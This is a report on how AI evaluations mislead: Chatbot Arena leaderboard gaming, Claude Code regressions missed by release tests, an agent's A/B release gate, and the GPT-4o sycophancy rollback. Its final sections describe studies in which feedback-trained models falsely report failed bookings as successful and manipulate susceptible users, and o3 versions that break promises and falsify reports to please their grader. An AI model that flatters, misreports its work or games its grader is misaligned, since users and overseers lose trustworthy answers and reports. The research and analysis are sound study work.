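A ranking can also mislead people if the model that voters judged isn't the one the public gets. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental did well on the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the public version to the site and changed their rules. According to Surge AI, a data company, the customised version answered "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

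Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism. The site let companies test several unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. In early 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main site and 16 more on the ranking for models that handle images, compared with ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so the counts are approximate.

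Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. If ten identical models each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 models, the expected error is about 20 points. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of those two scores overlap, so the difference is within what chance would produce. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits from chance differences.

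The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain from ten variants at about 100 points in one passage, but put the gain from 20 variants at about 50 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to about 1 point after another 27,000 votes.

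New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant these voters like best. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters resemble the people who will use the model, but Llama 4 shows how far a company can tailor a model to the voters. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public reply didn't address companies picking the best of many private scores.

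### Unequal access to data

Companies that connect their models directly to Chatbot Arena receive all the questions that visitors send to those models, so a model that appears in more comparisons gives its maker more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that 20.4% of the site's data went to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google, while 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models combined, whose weights anyone can download.

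LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies have more of these models. This explains the unequal data but doesn't remove the companies' advantage.

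To estimate how much data from the site helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of it. On Arena-Hard, the copy trained without this data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B. The copy with 30% of its training data from the site won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% for the copy with the most data from the site. So the training helped with the kind of question asked on the site without making the model better in general.

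LMArena fairly objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The two rankings match closely, so some advantage on the live site is likely, but the match might be weaker for a model trained specifically on the site's questions.

Some questions also recur from month to month. In Singh and colleagues' records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company that trains on one month's questions will therefore have seen part of the next month's test.

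### The site in 2026

Arena's rules now deal with much of the Llama 4 problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company that wants a published score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena labels scores from private tests "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But companies can still test several private variants, and Singh and colleagues' call for Arena to publish the scores of variants that are never released has not been met.

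Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes.

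Arena has also changed how it collects feedback. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier messages. Arena now estimates both effects and adjusts for them, much as it does for length.

For AI agents, Arena also uses behaviour such as downloaded files, retries and users' corrections. One of these measures at first checked only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Agents could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and those that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. A company that counts how often its own product fixes mistakes could easily make the same error.

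In July 2026, Arena also began ranking models with reward models built from its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Like Arena-Hard, this method ranks models without a new human vote for each answer, but it learns its preferences from the site's voters.

### What the votes can support

Comparisons between models seem more stable than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

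Individual voters became harsher over time, as far as the researchers could track them by network address, so new voters don't explain the whole change. Harder questions don't appear to explain it either, although the data didn't include the text of the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that people expect more as they get used to better AI.

This matters to any company that tracks its thumbs-down rate, because the rate can rise even if the product hasn't changed. The company can correct for this by keeping an old version fixed and having people judge it in the same months as the new one. When Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models as a reference, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

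Voters can consistently prefer a wrong answer. Surge AI checked 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that invented something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The true error rate is unclear, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in other ways of judging models, and Chiang and colleagues found that the site's voters agreed well with experts. Still, visitors who don't know the answer to their question will often have no way to notice a convincing mistake.

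Votes are even weaker evidence about safety. Someone who asks for help with a fraud may well vote for the model that provides it. Arena itself doesn't rely on preference votes to assess safety. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, checks for unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

A high score is good evidence that the people who chose to vote on the site tend to prefer a model's answers to its rivals'. That is a sensible reason for a shop to try the model in its support chat, but the shop would still need its own test cases to check whether the model gives the right return period for a kettle.

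## Declines that release tests miss, in Claude Code and a business-analysis agent

A product can pass all of its company's own tests and still get worse for users. This happened in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users complained for weeks before engineers could connect the complaints to particular changes. A study of a much smaller product, a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users, helps explain the delay by measuring the smallest decline that a release gate (the checks a new version must pass before users get it) detects.

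### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. The weights stayed the same, and developers who connected their own programs directly to the models had no such problems.

| Date | Change | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Less intelligent work | 7 April |
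| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| 16 April | Length limits in the prompt | Worse code | 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. At the "high" setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. In its internal tests, "medium" had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic had measured the small loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind it, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* isn't quite right to say that internal testing caught none of the three problems.

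The second change contained a bug. Claude's written reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that Claude can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also stores recent conversations temporarily in a cache, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. After an hour without activity, the conversation has left the cache and the system must process all of it again, which could mean 900,000 tokens in an extreme case that a member of the Claude Code team described. To reduce this processing, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which left Claude with hardly any record of why it had taken earlier steps. The repeated deletions also kept the requests out of the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their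 usage limits so quickly.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. A new line in the prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

### Why the cause was hard to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the ordinary variation in user feedback. The reports also didn't agree with each other. In late March, a programmer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle for an hour would have noticed neither problem, while one who used the default setting and left a session idle for longer than that could have had both. By 8 April, only the second problem remained. Together, the reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline with no single cause.

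The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed, so a test that runs a new session straight through would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

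Staff and customers also used the same model with different software around it. Good results for staff therefore didn't guarantee good results for customers, as Vishwarupe and colleagues would have predicted.

InfoQ describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that, over time, Claude more often edited code without reading it first. This helps an engineer more than a complaint that the tool "feels worse", because it identifies a particular behaviour to look for. Anthropic's account is consistent with the symptoms but doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

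Other figures from the time are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of a security company put the drop in Claude's code quality at 47%, without giving the method. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those tests compare different models, and the differences are tiny, so they are poor evidence that Claude Code declined during March.

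According to Nolan, Anthropic's first statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejects the charge that it wasn't open and says its account documented the causes in full. Independent developer Simon Willison agreed that the complaints had a real basis and that the models weren't at fault (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). A dismissive reply can also reduce the feedback a company receives, because a customer who cancels sends no more reports.

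### The wider test and the new controls

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than they had before the release. In one of these tests, the length limits caused a 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be the kind of chance result that turns up when a team runs many tests. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release.

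The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Testing each model separately is sensible because the same instruction can affect two models very differently. In an experiment with 180 conversations, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models a prompt asking them to help users check their answers. One model's score for helping users do this rose to the maximum, while another's didn't change.

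Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have, and that any change that might make Claude less capable would go out gradually, with a waiting period for problems to appear. This would have helped most with the March bug, since no one had thought to write a test for resumed sessions.

Better code review may help too. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and all the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. However, the engineers already knew which change to examine, so the result doesn't show how many false warnings Opus 4.7 would raise about the many harmless changes.

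### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had experienced similar trouble the previous summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, the software sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August sent more of them there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
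- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change made at about the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the model's options. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

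As in 2026, the reports contradicted each other. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others had none.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a coding agent makes an error and then repairs it, it still passes a test that checks only the finished code, although a user would have had a slower and more irritating session. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made user reports especially useful. In both years, Anthropic credited users' specific examples with helping it find the faults.

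After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. Neither would necessarily have caught the March 2026 bug. That bug was in Claude Code's handling of resumed sessions, so a check that sent questions directly to the models would have missed it.

### How many test cases a small decline needs

A 3% drop is easy to miss with a small set of tests, and easier still if a team compares only total scores. Suppose an old version passes 700 of 1,000 test cases and a new version passes 680. If the two versions had been tested on separate random sets of cases, a difference of that size could easily be luck. Because both ran on the same cases, the team can look at which results changed. If 30 cases went from pass to fail and only 10 went from fail to pass, a harmless change would produce a split at least that bad about one time in 900. If 150 got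 worse and 130 got better, the total still falls by 20, but a harmless change would produce a split at least that bad about one time in eight.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply this 1947 method to LLMs in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They needed it because some results change even when nothing important has. When they ran an unchanged model a second time, 1.3% of its results flipped between right and wrong. When they moved it to other hardware or software, which in theory makes no difference, up to 2.8% flipped. Rounding in the model's arithmetic causes these flips, so they can still occur when engineers turn off deliberate randomness. Their method correctly did not classify any of these harmless changes as a decline.

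Let *p* be the share of cases whose result flips in either direction, and δ the real drop in the pass rate. With *N* cases, the measured drop has a standard error of about √(*p*/*N*). It follows that a team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, needs about

*N* = 6.2*p*/δ².

If 10% of results flip, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 690 cases, and a 1-point drop about 6,200. With 200 cases, the team would miss a 3-point drop about 60% of the time. Kübler and colleagues used more than 20,000 questions to detect a 0.29-point drop in a model that stored some intermediate results less precisely. Coding agents take many steps, each of which can vary, so their results probably flip more often, which would require still more cases.

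A team can save money by leaving out test cases whose results almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping those questions removed nearly half of the work but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in later comparisons. This works for small, general declines but not for rare, specific faults. A test of a resumed Claude Code session, for example, would have passed every time until 26 March, so it would have been dropped.

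### Comparing two identical groups

Fixed test cases can't cover everything users do, so companies also compare versions on live users. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares measures such as the failure rate. As with fixed tests, a difference may be due to chance, but this is harder to judge with live users because each person sends several requests and people differ greatly.

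Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied this with SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their own team operates. It answers questions in a chat and can write long reports, which take about 15 minutes. They first removed 16.1% of the recorded turns (one request and the agent's response), which came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested questions. The reports for suggested questions were already stored, so only 0.2% of those requests went uncompleted, compared with 7.9% of real ones. Including them would have made the agent look more reliable than it was. The remaining data covered 8,537 turns from 1,136 users.

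Ren and Ahn checked their release gate with an A/A test, which compares two groups that used the same version, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. They randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures each time.

When the calculation treated every turn as independent, at least one of the seven measures raised a false alarm in 98% of the splits. If the turns really were independent of one another, and the measures were too, the figure would be about 28%. The difference comes from heavy users. Suppose each half contains 4,000 turns, and users normally repeat a request in 13.6% of them. If one user sent 200 of the turns in one half and repeated a request in 100 of those, that user alone would raise the half's rate to about 15.4%. A calculation that assumes 4,000 independent turns would treat that increase as significant.

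To fix this, Ren and Ahn calculate the uncertainty from differences between users, not between turns, so 200 turns from one person no longer count as 200 separate pieces of evidence. They also use half of the random splits to set the alarm threshold for each measure. Both steps helped reduce the share of splits with any false alarm, which fell to 4.5% on the other half. That figure may be somewhat optimistic, because every split reuses the same 1,136 people, and next month's users could vary more.

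### Inserting faults on purpose

A gate that never raised an alarm would pass every A/A test, so Ren and Ahn also measured what theirs could detect. They damaged the records of one half of the users, for example by blanking answers to imitate failures or by repeating an earlier request to imitate a frustrated user. They did this 300 times at each level of damage and found how much each measure had to rise before the gate raised an alarm in 80% of runs.

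| Measure | Normal level | False alarms when turns count as independent | Rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 36% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 30% | 9.7 points |
| Waiting time in normal chat | 40 seconds | 63% | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 76% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 18% | 35.5 points |
| Unprompted mention of the operating company | 1.6% | 34% | 2.1 points |
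| Misuse of a summary template | 1.1% | 24% | 1.5 points |

A rise of 3.2 points in failed turns would nearly double the failure rate, adding about 137 failures in one half of the data, and the gate would still miss it one time in five. Repeated requests would have to rise from 13.6% to 31.7% of turns for the gate to detect a change. The measure of repeats after a failure is even less sensitive, partly because only about 300 turns failed in the whole period, or roughly 150 in each half. Halving the smallest detectable rise would take about four times as many users, if the new users behaved like the present ones.

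Even with as many users as Anthropic has, a fault that affects only some of them can be hard to see in the average. If a bug affects one user in twenty and makes 20% more of that user's requests fail, the overall failure rate rises by only 1 point. Ren and Ahn spread their inserted faults randomly across users and acknowledge that real faults may cluster. A team could separately check groups where faults are likely, such as sessions resumed after an hour, but each group would contain fewer users, and each additional comparison would add another chance of a false alarm.

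The gate also leaves out the quality of answers, because LLM judges measure it on only a small sample. It therefore couldn't have detected a decline like the one that Anthropic's length limits caused, in which Claude still delivered code but the code was worse. The sampled checks were also unreliable at first because, to save money, the judges received only the beginning and end of long answers, typically about 6% of a report. About 90% of the reports appeared free of contradictions in these extracts, but when the judges read 20 reports in full, only one appeared free of them.

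These detection limits come from one agent, in one language, and the people who tested the gate also built it and run the product. They tested it only on stored records and haven't yet used it for a real release. The gate might detect much smaller changes in a product with steadier users. But any service with a few heavy users will have the same problem with false alarms if it counts every turn as independent.

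### Users who leave and users who come back

Live measures also depend on what users do after a bad answer. Ren and Ahn point out that users may leave without complaining when the agent fails them. They had LLM judges examine 107 sessions, with a higher share of difficult ones than a random sample would have. They then used fixed rules to class 14 as smooth, 34 as a struggle and 13 as blocked, meaning the user gave up or became frustrated. The other 46 each contained a single request and no sign of what the user thought of the answer. Counting those 46 as successes would give a success rate of 56%, but only 23% of the 61 sessions with visible evidence went smoothly.

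Ren and Ahn record the 46 as unobserved outcomes and look for later evidence, such as whether the user returned. Across all the data, users came back after 71.5% of the single-request sessions, but the outcomes of the other 28.5% remain unknown. Automated use provides even less feedback. A Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ notes that a programmer at the keyboard sees a drop in quality and can correct it, while an automated process may carry on for several tasks before anyone notices.

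A return doesn't necessarily mean that the user was happy or loyal either, because many users came back to do the same work again after a failure. After a session that ended in failure, 79.1% of users returned within seven days, compared with 60.4% after a successful one. The returning user's new request closely resembled the last one in 38.6% of cases after a failure, compared with 6.4% after a success. The typical gap before returning was 9 minutes after a failure and 18 hours after a success.

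When Ren and Ahn excluded returns to redo the same work, the return rates became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success. This result is more plausible, but it isn't good evidence that failures drive users away, because the margins of error overlap. The new definition also excludes the kind of return that failures cause, so it would have lowered the first figure more than the second even if failures drove no one away. It counts a user who redoes failed work and then stays for years the same as one who redoes it and never returns.

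Waiting time can mislead in a similar way. In SharpInsight's normal chat, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds failed, compared with at most 0.2% of those taking between 10 seconds and two minutes. If more requests failed quickly, the average wait would fall and the agent would seem to have improved. Ren and Ahn therefore require that a measure not improve when an earlier stage of the agent's work gets worse. Average waiting time would not meet that requirement unless the team calculated it only for successful answers.

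## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in an A/B test, but on 27 April the company decided to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Unlike the faults in Claude Code, which had annoyed users, this one raised the scores users gave.

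When someone mockingly asked the updated GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes worse behaviour, with the model also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

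The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' comments had made the model's flattery clear. Late that night, engineers changed ChatGPT's prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery but didn't change the model's weights. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't return to an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

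### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

For each GPT-4o update, engineers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI was already training the model with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes answers with a high combined score more likely, so the weight of each reward affects what the model learns. Adding a reward reduces the others' share of the combined score, even if their weights stay the same.

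Suppose a user asks about the cereal café, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The original reward gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose engineers are also considering a reward for a warm tone, which happens to give the same scores as the ratings. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

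| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 70% original, 30% ratings | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 70% original, 30% warmth | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 40% original, 30% ratings, 30% warmth | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The honest answer still scores higher when either new reward is added alone, so an engineer who tests the two changes separately will find nothing wrong. When both are added, the flattering answer scores higher. The original reward still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin, but it now makes up too little of the total to outweigh the new rewards. This happens once the two new rewards together make up more than about 44% of the weight.

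### Why each check failed

The offline tests ran the new model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But maths problems contain little for a sycophantic model to agree with, and OpenAI later concluded that its tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered malicious users seeking help with something harmful, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks a sincere question. It also tested high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured invented facts and deception too, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

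Engineers had made many candidate versions and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for the A/B test, which they ran on some users. The test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

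The A/B test result was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The test used new conversations but still measured user approval, and training had already rewarded the model for getting thumbs-ups. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the model had become more useful or only that it had become better at winning approval.

Experienced staff also did a "vibe check" of each new model by talking with it at length, and some said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results.

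Managers gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. Willison considers this OpenAI's biggest mistake. No release test measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to set against the A/B test. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

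A simple test for sycophancy is to give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and check whether its verdict changes. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knew the sequence of events, the new reward and the missing test directly, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

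Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the simpler explanation that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The best way to settle the matter would be to retrain the same model without the rating reward and compare the two versions on a sycophancy test, but neither account includes this experiment. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

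It also isn't clear how new the use of ratings was. In its first statement, OpenAI described teaching its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down as if this were normal practice, but in the later one it described an additional reward in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI used ratings differently for earlier versions, such as to select example conversations.

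### Promises and later tests

OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- let some users try certain versions early and comment on them;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

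In the earlier statement, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, train models explicitly against sycophancy and offer a choice of personalities. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using ratings as a reward.

OpenAI published sycophancy results three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-4o's successor. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

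This is a large improvement, but part of it may be specific to the test. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the score in training and in the test, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that grader detected while keeping other kinds. The A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users. But a person or a model still had to label those answers, and OpenAI gave only the relative fall, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after.

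Later reports concentrate on related harms. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. A model that never encourages dependence can still praise a bad business plan, so these tests don't replace a sycophancy test. In May 2026, an OpenAI research lead said that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant was less sycophantic but gave no figure, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy. In October, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

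The August update led to another conflict between tests. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable messages tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway because it hadn't seen an increase in such messages in tests with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This was a better reason than the one it had in April 2025, because the live test measured bad answers rather than user satisfaction. The simulations were also deliberately difficult. But dangerous conversations are rare, so a live test can easily miss a change in how the model handles them.

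### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, an experiment showed that training on ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other LLMs played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to produce more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

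In one setting, the model tried to make a booking for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted this, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

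At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second setting susceptible and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were easily led. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

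A simple calculation shows why training on users' ratings favours a model that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement, while for the susceptible 2% of users these figures are reversed. Giving everyone honest advice gets an approval rate of 78.8%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.2%. Giving most users honest advice and the susceptible few encouragement gets 80%, the highest rate possible, so a company that chose the version with the best average rating would choose this manipulative one.

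The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little in the harmful-habits setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another LLM remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

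Standard sycophancy tests often missed the change too. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Safety examples sometimes improved the test scores without making the model less harmful. So if OpenAI had used a general sycophancy test in April 2025, the test could have caught flattery aimed at all users but might have missed manipulation of a few.

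Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do if such people exist, but not how many there are. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This makes a susceptible minority plausible, although people prone to delusions won't necessarily give a thumbs-up to harmful advice. Some people may also rate answers dishonestly to change what a model learns.

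### Models that side with the grader

A model trained by reward might learn something more general than flattery: to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This would be hard to notice, because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards whenever the two match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by making what the developers want differ from what the grader rewards.

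The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

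A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports.

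Documents that mention honesty so often could change a model's behaviour just by drawing attention to it, so the researchers compared two copies with opposite beliefs instead of testing one. Højmark and colleagues used the same method with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across these 14 tests, later versions again sided more with the grader. The stage of training made comparatively little difference when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

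The o3 versions had no safety training and their graders were automated, so the study isn't evidence about how thumbs-up ratings affect a model. But it is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's remedy for sycophancy. A model that follows its grader could be frank when it recognises a sycophancy test and flatter people when it expects them to rate it. A good score would then show only that it can recognise the test. The researchers didn't study flattery, but they expect models like this to make safety tests in general less informative.

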